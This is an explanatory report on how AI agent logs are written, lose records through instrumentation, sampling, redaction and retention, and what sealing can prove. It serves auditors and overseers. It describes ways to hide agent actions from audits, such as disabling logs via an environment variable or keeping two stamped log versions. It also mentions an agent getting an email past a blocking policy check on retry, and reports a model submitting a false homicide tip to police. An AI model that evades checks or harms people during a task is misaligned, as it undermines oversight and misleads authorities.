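# When AI Operators Control the Logs: Missing Records and How Oversight Can Deal with Them

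## Agent logs and who writes them

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. Software called a harness passes messages between the model and the tools, carries out the tool calls and usually writes the log. The organisation that runs the agent, called the operator, controls that logging. Anyone who later wants to find out what the agent did, such as a regulator, an auditor or someone the agent harmed, therefore depends heavily on the records the operator chose to keep.

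### An example run

A law firm uses an agent to prepare and send documents. An employee asks it to send a case summary to an outside lawyer. The agent reads the case folder, queries the client database, and drafts an email with the summary attached. When it tries to send the email, an automatic policy check blocks it because the attachment includes a client's bank details. The agent edits the attachment and tries again. The employee approves, and the email goes out. The next day the outside lawyer reports that the email contained information the firm should not have disclosed.

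This is a made-up case, and it combines two scenarios from recent papers. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an agent that gets an email through on a second attempt after a policy check blocked the first. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, follow a firm's document agent through a month of outgoing mail. An investigator looking into the law firm's email would want at least these entries:

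| Step | What the entry should contain | What the investigator can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the folder | The files it opened, their versions, the time, and whose instruction it was following | Whether the disclosed information came from the folder |
| Agent queries the database | The query and the data that came back | Whether the agent fetched more than the task needed |
| Policy check blocks the first email | The draft, the recipient, and the rule that applied, with its version | What the agent first tried to send |
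| Agent tries again | The new draft and a link to the blocked one | Whether the edit removed the problem or only got it past the check |
| Employee approves | Who approved, when, and for which recipient and attachment | Whether the approval covers the email that went out |
| Mail system delivers | Recipient, time, and a hash of the attachment | Whether the lawyer received what the employee approved |

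A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. It changes if the file changes, so two attachments with the same hash have the same contents.

The blocked attempt and the retry are easy to overlook. If the log holds only the database query and the delivered email, the investigator sees only that the agent looked something up and wrote to a lawyer. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor with such a log cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent got around the policy check. They add that agent tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as distinct phases of a run.

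Logged approvals also need careful interpretation. In an illustrative record from Zhao and colleagues, an agent emails a document to a press address, and its log shows that someone using an employee's account confirmed the message in the agent's own chat window. The firm's policy required a permission from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, but the server had none on file. The confirmation in the agent's log shows that the interface registered a click. Even a proper permission would not show what the person understood when giving it.

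### What goes into a log

Telemetry is data that a running system emits about its own activity. This is close to the definition in the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for such data. A log is the part of the telemetry that someone stores. (NIST, the US standards institute, describes a log more broadly as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks.) The distinction between telemetry and logs matters because an operator can watch everything an agent does without storing any of it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a messaging app that filters out harmful messages in real time without keeping chat logs.

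An operator can also keep plenty of unhelpful telemetry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the telemetry from its coding agent into metrics, log events and traces. Metrics are running totals of things like cost and tool decisions. Log events are structured records, one for each prompt, model request, error or tool result, and traces record the steps of an interaction. A firm that stored only the metrics would know how often its staff had rejected a tool call, but not which calls they had rejected.

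The email part of the law firm's log might look like this, in a simplified version of the format in Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for its Cowork agent:

```
41  10:02:09  send_email  decision=reject  source=hook
42  10:06:31  send_email  decision=accept  source=user_temporary
43  10:06:32  send_email  success=true     duration_ms=412
```

The first column numbers the events in order. Line 41 records the block, where "hook" means the automatic check. Line 42 records the employee's approval of the second attempt, and line 43 records the sending.

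These three log lines contain only metadata, meaning data about an event, such as its time, the tool and the outcome. They omit the email's recipient, text and any attachment, so an investigator can't learn from them who received it. Cowork logs this way by default, and an administrator on the operator's side has to turn on the capture of prompts and tool details. Cowork also exports nothing until that administrator supplies the address of a collector, the server that receives the events. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of common field names still in development, also makes message content opt-in and warns that it probably contains sensitive information, which is a good reason to record less. The agent's name, version and conversation identifier are to be recorded when they are available.

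A log's integrity is easy to confuse with its completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed stored entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every event of the relevant kind. If someone at the firm later deletes line 41, the log loses its integrity. A seal, which is a hash chain, signature or similar device that reveals later changes, could expose the deletion. But if the harness never records blocked attempts, the log contains only the approval and the sending. That log is incomplete, even though nobody has changed either entry and a seal over them would still pass verification.

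Nian and colleagues measure how much a record lacks in two ways. Action coverage rate is the share of relevant steps that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of needed details that survive, averaged over the steps that appear. The three-line log does well on coverage because it includes all four email steps (the blocked attempt, the retry, the approval and the delivery), with line 42 showing both the retry and the approval. But if the investigator needs the time, recipient, text, attachment and outcome of the delivery, line 43 supplies only two of the five, a fidelity score of 0.4 for that step. A gap is a relevant event, or a needed detail of one, that is absent from the record for any reason.

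### Who sees what

Several parties besides the law firm could see part of the run. The table lists what each would typically know without asking the operator.

| Party | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the law firm) | Everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, if it keeps it | What recipients do with the results |
| Provider (the company supplying the model) | Messages to the model and the model's replies | What the tools really did, beyond the results that the harness passes back |
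| Harness maker | Its own code, and so which events the harness can record | Individual runs, unless the software reports back |
| Tool owner (say, an outside email service) | Calls to its own tool and their results | The rest of the run, including an email blocked before it reached the service |
| Counterparty (the outside lawyer) | The effect: an email with an attachment | What produced it and why |
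| Regulator | Complaints and public reports | The run itself |
| Auditor | Whatever other parties hand over | The run itself |

One company can fill several of these roles. The provider may also be the operator, and a firm that builds its own harness is also the harness maker.

The operator is by far the best placed to see what an agent does. Chan and colleagues note that the organisation running an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy, while a tool's owner sees only the agent's interactions with that tool. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the run's record. An auditor, in the paper's words, "was not there", and has only that record to go on.

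The provider's records are the most promising alternative source for the model's own output. In one set of test runs, Dai and colleagues compared the provider's stored copy of the model calls with a ledger they kept outside the harness, and the two matched byte for byte. But such a copy may not exist, because some model services, as Chan and colleagues describe, promise business customers not to log any inputs or outputs.

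Counterparties have the opposite problem, because they see the result of an agent's action without knowing what led to it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, when its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The explanation of how the tip came about had to come from Anthropic, which was running the model.

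It also matters who controls a second record. The law firm may run its own mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through and that logs deliveries. This log is a separate record because something other than the harness writes it, but it is not independent, since that would require a writer and holder outside the operator's control. Zhao and colleagues treat a gateway run by another team as outside the control of the team running the agent. That is reasonable if only the agent team is under suspicion. A regulator with doubts about the whole firm should trust the gateway log less, because both teams answer to the same management.

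### Four reasons for a missing entry

Say the investigator looks for the employee's approval and finds nothing that ties one to the email. Any of four histories could lie behind this:

1. Nobody approved. The agent sent the email without permission.
2. The employee approved, but the harness never captured it. Dai and colleagues caught one widely used harness refusing some of a model's replies and saving neither the reply nor the refusal.
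3. The employee approved and the harness wrote an entry, but left out the recipient and attachment, so nobody can match it to this email.
4. The employee approved and a full entry existed, but the firm later lost it. In the case that Zhao and colleagues work through, an hour of the authorisation server's log disappears during a storage migration.

The firm broke its approval rule only if nobody approved. In the other three histories, it has a gap in its records, which may be a serious failing but a different one. For the lost hour, Zhao and colleagues advise declaring the question undecidable, naming the record that would have settled it, and reporting the loss as a separate finding. Reporting a breach would be an error, because someone may have approved.

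A second record can reveal a discrepancy without showing its cause. In another part of the same worked case, the mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. It is also possible that a person used the same account, in which case nothing is missing from the agent's log.

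Some design choices make it easier to tell why a record is missing. If a log's counter goes up by exactly one with each event, a jump from 41 to 43 suggests that an entry was lost or deleted. But an event that the harness never captured gets no number, so it leaves no jump. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, to distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that went unrecorded, and they treat this as an open problem. These choices have to be made before an incident, because later analysis cannot recover a detail that every entry omits and that left no other trace in the record.

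### What depends on these records

The most obvious use of agent logs is to investigate incidents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) look for the causes of an incident in the agent's design, its surroundings and its reasoning errors. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. If a web page with hidden instructions tricked the law firm's agent into disclosing client data, for example, the agent's written reasoning might show how. Public incident databases rarely contain such material because it is sensitive and reporting is voluntary. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and operators to keep it and give it to investigators on request.

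Compliance checks need less narrative and more precision. A rule such as "no attachment leaves the firm without prior approval" can be checked only if the log has the fields the rule mentions. Nian and colleagues prove that if a required field is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the rule is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

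Several parties can be involved in a single action by an AI agent, which complicates questions of liability. For example, an employee instructs an agent, the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, and the second agent calls an outside service. The log may show only that last call, which identifies the second agent but not the first agent or the employee. A record of the full chain would not decide who is legally responsible, but a court or insurer would know whose conduct to examine.

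Operators also assure the public and their customers that, for example, a person approves every external email, every action is logged, or the agent is safe to deploy. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it can't be checked even with full access to the logs.

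When the operator chooses what to record, an overseer can more easily show that a safeguard failed than that it always worked. Suppose the claim is that a person approves every external email. The overseer can refute this by showing that the agent sent one email for which a complete record of approvals has no entry. To confirm it, the overseer needs evidence that no unapproved email went out unrecorded, and the operator's own log cannot provide that.

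## How an agent's actions go missing from its log

A record of an agent's action goes through several stages before an investigator can read it, and at each stage someone's decision can remove it or strip out details. The table shows the usual stages, using the law firm's email as the example. The order varies between products, and some products skip a stage.

| Stage | Who usually sets the rule | What could go wrong for the law firm |
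|---|---|---|
| Instrumentation (code that writes a record when something happens) | Harness maker, or the developer of a custom tool | The blocked attempt produces no entry |
| Choice of fields | Harness maker sets the default; the operator can sometimes add to it | The entry omits the recipient |
| Sampling | Operator's engineers | The system drops the whole run to save space |
| Redaction | Operator's privacy or security staff | A filter deletes the email's text |
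| Export | Operator's administrator | The entry never leaves the machine that wrote it |
| Retention | Operator's administrator | The entry expires before anyone complains |
| Search | Whoever designs the identifiers | Nothing links the entry to the email |

### Instrumentation

An action leaves no log entry if nobody has written code to record it, and no later setting can create one. Custom tools are an obvious place for this to happen. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers spans, which are records of single operations within a trace, such as a model request or a tool call. It notes that application code often runs tools directly, and it encourages developers to add logging by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation misses. If the law firm's developers built their own email tool and skipped this step, the trace could show that the agent drafted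 an email but omit that it sent it.

An AI gateway, a server that relays an agent's requests to the model, similarly misses some activity because it records only the traffic that passes through it. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article published by the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) says that planning, retrieval and tool calls inside the application need separate instrumentation.

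Some products let the operator switch recording off. Agent Mesh, a system for running groups of agents, has audit logging on by default, but Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* explains how to disable it for each component. The software then keeps enforcing its access rules but records nothing about them. The operator can disable logging in the configuration file or through an environment variable, a setting passed to the program from outside that file. The environment variable takes priority, so an auditor who reads only the configuration file could see "enabled: true" for a component that has recorded nothing for months. The software does note in its general log that audit logging is off, which helps if the operator kept that log.

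### Gaps built into the harness

A harness can also lose events while its logging is on and working as designed. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, most of them for coding. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the running harness. Just three keep an audit log that the harness only ever adds to. Fourteen of the sixteen either keep no durable record of a session or rewrite or delete that record in normal operation.

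A language model read each framework's code three times for this audit and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample didn't include this property. The audit covers only what the frameworks ship with, so it would miss a recorder that an operator had added. It also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

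SWE-agent, one of the sixteen, is the coding harness mentioned earlier that rejected replies without recording them. It accepts only one tool call per reply, so when a model sends several, it rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It also rejects calls with an argument it doesn't accept. The model receives the rejection and tries again.

Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent 28 times, as released, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. They compared each saved record with their own ledger of the traffic between harness and model. In 19 of the 28 runs, the record looked complete and orderly but lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 were missing because the model had sent several calls at once, 14 because of an unaccepted argument, and 2 for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

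This was a design fault, not concealment. The harness told the model about each rejection and applied the same rule whatever the call was for. Dai and colleagues make no claim about what any framework's developers intended. The rejected calls never ran, so the missing records are mostly of attempts, such as the law firm's blocked email, but an investigator may care a great deal about what an agent tried to do.

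The size of the gap depended on the model. With a slightly higher threshold for counting a record as misleading, SWE-agent produced misleading records on 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An operator could therefore create a gap in its log by switching models, without changing any logging setting. Across the five harnesses that Dai and colleagues ran, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, and the other four harnesses produced 2.

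### Which details an entry keeps

Like Anthropic's Cowork, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave message content out of the log by default. For tool calls, they recommend recording the tool's name but make the arguments and the result opt-in. For an email tool, the arguments would normally include the recipient and the text. OpenTelemetry gives several reasons for leaving this content out: it may be sensitive, it is often large, storing it costs money, regulations may restrict it, and the people allowed to see operational data aren't always allowed to see user data. For production systems, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span.

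That text was written before the conventions moved to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the conventions' old page, directs readers to the new location. According to Wang, the move happened in June 2026, and as of 21 August the conventions were still in development, with no official release. Capturing content was still opt-in.

With OpenTelemetry, an operator can choose to log the content, but Agent Mesh's audit records of security decisions never include tool arguments, prompts or the model's replies. Solace also doesn't support add-ons that insert extra fields. The aim is to keep customer data out of the audit log. As a result, when an agent calls a customer database, the entry names the tool and the user but not the customer whose file the agent opened.

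Redaction removes details that an earlier stage captured. For example, TrueFoundry's gateway has an "Exclude Request Data" option, which strips inputs and outputs from the traces it exports and leaves token counts, response times and model details. Shortening long entries can also remove details. The registry of field names in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* allows logging tools to offer filters that shorten messages. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, a coding harness called cline kept shortened copies of long files in 6 of 28 runs, although the model had received more of the text. If the client's bank details were in the missing part, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent had never seen them.

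### Sampling and filtering

Sampling means keeping only a fraction of traces, usually to save storage. In the simplest method, the sampler chooses whether to keep a trace as the operation starts. For a tool call, the only field that OpenTelemetry lists as important for that decision is the type of operation. The tool hasn't run yet, so the sampler can't give priority to calls that will fail. An operator can instead decide after the run has finished, but must hold every trace until then.

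Sampling can also separate message content from the span that gives its context. When an operator stores content separately, OpenTelemetry advises uploading it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The law firm could then have the text of an email in one store but no span that points to it.

Filters based on severity cause a more systematic loss. Programs label each record with a level, such as DEBUG for fine detail, INFO for routine events and WARN for problems, and the operator chooses the lowest level to keep. Agent Mesh logs a denied request to use a tool at WARN and a granted one at DEBUG. An operator that keeps INFO and above, which is a common choice, would therefore keep every denial but lose every grant. Its log would still show that a tool ran, because successful tool runs are logged at INFO, but it would lack the entry listing the permissions on which the software allowed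 the call.

### Export and retention

Many products produce records in one place and store them in another, and the operator has to connect the two. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a test version of an activity report for the agents on GitLab's software development platform. If customers run their own AI gateway, the report shows no events until they configure the gateway to forward them.

Storage is a separate setting that is off by default. Someone with the Owner or Security Manager role must turn it on for a group or project before GitLab writes session data to a database. Live streaming of the events works either way, so a team could watch its agents in real time and have no stored session data to give an investigator a month later. A group can also lock storage on or off, which prevents its projects from disabling or enabling it themselves.

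Solace's Agent Mesh has no audit database or retention schedule of its own. By default, it sends audit records to the program's error output, where they are mixed with ordinary operational messages. The operator has to collect the records and decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

Retention periods matter most when a problem is discovered late. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip more than eleven weeks after its model submitted it. An operator that kept logs for 30 days would have already deleted those from the day of the submission.

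### Search

Even a stored log entry is of little use if nobody can connect it to the decision it concerns. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that carried out identity checks on applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents' tool calls were logged, but nobody could trace the logs to the cases they belonged to. The company, whose security thinking had centred on attacks, learned this from an internal audit. This was a problem because US credit law requires lenders to give specific, accurate reasons when they turn someone down, and several agents could contribute to one outcome. Guda and colleagues found that recording model calls wasn't enough and that they also had to record the messages passing between agents. Their evidence comes from a single deployment, described by people who worked on it.

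Small choices about identifiers can have the same effect. Agent Mesh's operational logs carry a trace identifier from end to end, but its audit records don't, so an investigator has to match the two through a task identifier. GitLab's default setup records a service account as the author of an agent's event and puts the name of the person who started the session in a separate field. Someone who searched the author field for that person's name would find nothing from those sessions.

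### Measuring the loss

Action coverage rate and record fidelity, the two measures from Nian and colleagues introduced earlier, describe missing steps and missing details. Two more measures describe missing phases, where a phase is a run of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as a retry or an approval.

The law firm's full run had six steps in five phases: gathering material (two steps), the blocked attempt, the retry, the approval and the delivery. Suppose the log contains only the database query and the delivery. The query entry omits the data that came back, and the delivery entry includes the recipient and time but not the attachment's hash.

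| Measure | Calculation | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant steps with at least one recorded field, divided by all relevant steps | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Record fidelity | Share of needed fields that survive for each recorded step, averaged over those steps | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases that the record reveals, divided by all phases | 2/5 = 0.40 |
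| Gap burden | Total length of the phases that the record doesn't reveal | 3 steps |

Gap burden is included because phase coverage does not measure how many steps are missing. A log with a phase coverage of 0.9 might be missing one step or a thousand.

An auditor can calculate only record fidelity from the log alone. The other three measures require the true number of steps or phases, which an incomplete log doesn't provide. Dai and colleagues could quantify SWE-agent's losses because they had a second record. If every tool call counts as a relevant step, the harness's action coverage in those 28 runs was 375 out of 412, or 0.91.

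### Why one missing field matters so much

Nian and colleagues prove in a few lines that one missing field can make a machine-checkable rule undecidable. They define a rule as decidable only if the relevant entries together contain every field the rule needs. The result follows almost directly from that definition, and they say it isn't deep.

Omitting a field from every log entry has large practical consequences because many rules can depend on the same field. Suppose a law firm's AI agent sends emails, and every entry in its log omits the recipient. The firm then can't use the log to check that an approval named the right recipient, that no client received another client's file, or that emails went only to approved addresses.

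If a log samples emails at random and fully records 20% of them, an auditor can still find violations and estimate how common they are. The auditor can do neither for these three rules if the log includes every email but omits the recipients. Agent Mesh excludes tool arguments from its audit log, so the log alone can't be used to check any rule about what a tool sent, although another record, such as a mail server's, might supply the missing field.

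### A worked example

Moderate losses add up quickly. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Stage | Share that survives | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | | 1,000 |
| Instrumentation | 95% | 950 |
| Sampling | 20% | 190 |
| Needed fields present | 90% | 171 |
| Retention | 80% | 137 |

An investigator has a usable record of about 137 actions, or 14%. Most of the loss comes from sampling. Keeping every trace would raise the number of usable records to 684, while perfect instrumentation would raise it only to 144. The surviving log would also look good to someone with nothing to compare it with, because nine in ten of the 152 actions it covers would have every field the investigator needs.

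A complete record is less likely to survive when an incident spreads over several traces. Suppose one agent hands a job to a second, which calls an outside service, and each of the three independently keeps 20% of its own traces. All three traces of the job survive only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and none survives about 51% of the time. In the remaining 48% or so, the investigator has one or two of the three and may mistake a partial record for a complete one. If the systems shared a single sampling decision, all three traces would survive 20% of the time.

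These figures assume that each stage loses actions at random, but real losses can be concentrated in one kind of action. SWE-agent lost the calls its own rules rejected, and a severity filter can remove every access grant. An incident made up of such actions could be entirely missing from a log with high average coverage.

### Why the log doesn't reveal the cause

Three law firms' logs could all lack the blocked email for different reasons. At the first firm, the harness has no code for recording blocked attempts. At the second, an engineer filtered them out last year because they cluttered the dashboard. At the third, a manager ordered the same filter to keep them from an auditor. The remaining entries could be identical, because the log contains what the software wrote under its settings, not why someone chose those settings. An operator could use any of the switches described above for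 ordinary reasons of privacy, cost or clutter, or to hide something.

Default settings can help explain why records are missing. GitLab's storage is off until someone turns it on, so a missing history may mean only that nobody did. Agent Mesh's audit log is on by default, so if it is empty for a component that was in use, someone probably disabled it or failed to collect or keep its output. Even if someone disabled it, they may have done so for a test and forgotten about it. A dated record of who changed the settings would help narrow down the cause, especially if a change came just before an audit or just after an incident. But the operator usually keeps that record too.

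## What sealed logs prove and what they cannot

A seal can show that nobody has changed a log's entries since the harness wrote them, but not that the harness recorded everything it should have. Few agent systems can even detect changes to stored entries. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two have records that reveal tampering.

### A hash chain in four entries

The simplest seal is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Here is a chain for the law firm's email, with invented hashes of four characters. (SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.)

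| No. | Entry | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent queries the client database | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Policy check blocks the email | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | Employee approves the email | a93f | 52d8 |
| 4 | Mail system delivers the email | 52d8 | e04b |

The program computes each hash from the entry's text and the previous hash. Suppose someone at the firm later edits entry 2 to show that the policy check allowed the email. The hash of entry 2 is now 1b66, but entry 3 still contains a93f, so the two no longer match. To make every link match again, the person has to put 1b66 into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3, and then update each later entry in the same way. The only remaining trace of the edit is that the last hash is no longer e04b. Outsiders can detect this only if one of them kept a copy of e04b.

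Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain like this by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those made to the last event, because no later entry contains that event's hash. It also missed all ten forks, which are alternative versions of the log in which all the links fit, like the law firm's repaired chain. Comparing the log with hashes published earlier exposed every fork.

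### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A digital signature ties a log to whoever holds a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so an outsider can't forge the firm's log. But the firm can still rewrite the log and sign it again. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), a standard for signing system logs, warns, "Any party that controls a private key can sign anything it pleases."

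Changing the key after each entry limits what an intruder can alter undetected. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* described a machine that derives a new key after each entry and destroys the old one. A trusted computer elsewhere has the first key and can use it to check the whole log. An intruder who takes over after entry 50 has no key for the first 50 entries, so the check will reveal any change to them. But Schneier and Kelsey add that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. An operator that owns the machine controls it from the first entry and can keep copies of the old keys.

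An outside timestamp keeps even the operator from rewriting a log undetected. The firm sends its latest hash to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. The service never sees the log, but the firm cannot later change an entry the hash covers without contradicting the stamp. Surety, which has run a chain of hashes since 1995, has published its current hash in The New York Times, so anyone faking an old entry would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes 2018 photos of the published hash.

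A timestamping service will stamp any hash it receives. A firm could keep two versions of its log, one with the blocked email and one without, get both stamped every night, and later produce whichever version suited it.

A public append-only log makes this harder, because anyone can see everything the firm has submitted under its name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes such logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root. If the law firm's four entries were in such a tree, the log could prove that entry 3 was there by supplying two hashes, that of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. A checker would use these and entry 3 to compute the root, then compare it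 with the published root. With a million entries, the proof would need about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so no earlier entry has been removed.

The company running a public log could still show different versions to different people, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. A log also contains only what someone submits. The designers of certificate logs answered that browsers would eventually refuse any unlogged certificate, making it useless, but an email reaches its recipient whether or not anyone logs it.

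### What sealing achieves

Sealing is valuable because it commits an operator to an account before it knows which events will be questioned. The law firm's email goes out one day and the complaint arrives the next. If the firm published its log's hash overnight, it can no longer delete the blocked attempt or add an approval that nobody gave undetected. The blocked attempt could still be missing if the firm left it out at the time, either because it already expected trouble or because it never recorded blocked attempts.

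This protection begins only when the hash leaves the firm. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that if an agent takes one action a second and the operator publishes a hash every 100 events, the operator can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log at any time. They estimate that publishing on a cheap blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Publishing every ten events would cut the exposed period to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23. The system adds about 48 millionths of a second to each event. If these projections from a prototype hold, neither expense nor processing time is a good reason to leave an agent's log unsealed. An operator can also delay publication, so somebody has to check that the hashes arrive on time.

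Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties have agreed in advance on whom to trust.

### An event that never reaches the log

Now suppose the firm's harness has no code for recording blocked attempts. The agent does exactly what it did before, but the log looks like this:

| No. | Entry | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
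|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent queries the client database | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee approves the email | 7c1e | 3d90 |
| 3 | Mail system delivers the email | 3d90 | b6f2 |

Every link in the chain fits, the firm's signature verifies, the timestamp is genuine, and a public log can prove that it has held b6f2 since that night. An auditor who ran these checks would find nothing wrong and would correctly conclude that nobody had altered the log. Similarly, in a test by Dai and colleagues, a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers had introduced.

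Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness a "non-goal" of their recorder, which protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives every event. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log contains no sign of it. They suggest running the software that passes on tool calls inside secure hardware, which could prove to outsiders that the software is a published, unmodified program. That would make a bypass harder, but they leave it to future work.

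### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues prove this limit formally. They consider claims that every action of a given kind complies with a policy, and assign each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish that one such action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable.

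Their model has two kinds of record-keeper. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may omit actions but never invents them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

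Suppose the policy requires approval for every email. In one history, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In another, it also sends email C, which nobody approved, and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give both the same verdict. A sound rule can only return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

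The paper's result on coverage generalises this. A sound rule can never return "supported" if a violation could always have occurred without changing the independent records the rule uses. The paper also shows that signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by outsiders protect the integrity of the entries they cover, but cannot show that the log is complete if those entries are only the ones the audited party submitted. Email C was never submitted, so its absence changes no signature or checkpoint.

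These proofs are short and follow closely from the definitions. They are useful in practice because auditors can check, before examining any cryptography, whether the agent could have broken the rule without changing any record that the operator doesn't write. If it could, no seal on the operator's log can support the claim that the agent followed the rule. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a chained and timestamped log for agents, states that an auditor can verify completeness as well as integrity without trusting the operator, but this can be true only of decisions that produced a record. If a tool call bypassed the system, the log and its timestamps would look the same as if the agent had never made the call.

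Some of the model's assumptions favor operators. For example, it assumes they don't invent entries, though real operators may. Allowing for invented entries would only make claims harder to support. The model is also stricter than ordinary auditing because it requires certainty. If an auditor checked a random sample of deliveries and found no violations, that would be good evidence that violations were rare, but the claim would still be undecidable under the model. Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and how large an error must be to matter. Financial auditors consider both, though they too test completeness by tracing from outside records into a company's books.

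### Why refuting a claim is easier

The model also explains why an overseer can refute a claim of full compliance more easily than confirm it. If the gateway recorded the agent sending email C, and a complete log of approvals contains no approval that covers that email, the claim is false in every history that fits these records.

Supporting a claim that no violation occurred requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared. Even a perfect gateway log is not enough if the agent could send email by another route.

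Refuting a claim can also require a complete record. A single delivery record can prove that an agent broke a rule against emailing journalists. But if the rule is that someone must approve each email, the breach is a missing approval, and the auditor needs to know that the approval log is complete. Otherwise, someone might have approved the email without the approval appearing in the log.

### The March emails

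Zhao and colleagues apply the verdicts to an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. They wrote the records to illustrate the reasoning and ran no agent, so the case is not evidence of how often such problems occur.

The firm's statement is too vague to check, so a narrower claim replaces it. The new claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, before the agent sends such an email, a signed-in person must use the firm's authorisation server to approve a permission that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash. One permission can cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them as a batch.

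| What the auditor has | Finding | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The agent could email any domain | Undecidable, because a configuration contains no emails |
| An email of 4 March on which the agent, server and gateway logs agree | Met the policy | Not enough for support until every other delivery has been matched |
| An email of 6 March to a press address, with no permission in the server's log | Broke the policy | Contradicted |
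| An email whose log entry names no permission, with the server's log for that hour lost | Undecidable | Cannot be supported while this is unresolved |
| A signed agent log with three emails, where the gateway shows four | The fourth email is undecidable | Cannot be supported while this is unresolved |

For the 4 March email, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment hash. Three separately written records therefore match.

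The 6 March email alone is enough to contradict the claim. But this assumes that the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved that email. If the lost hour fell within that period, the 6 March email would be undecidable too.

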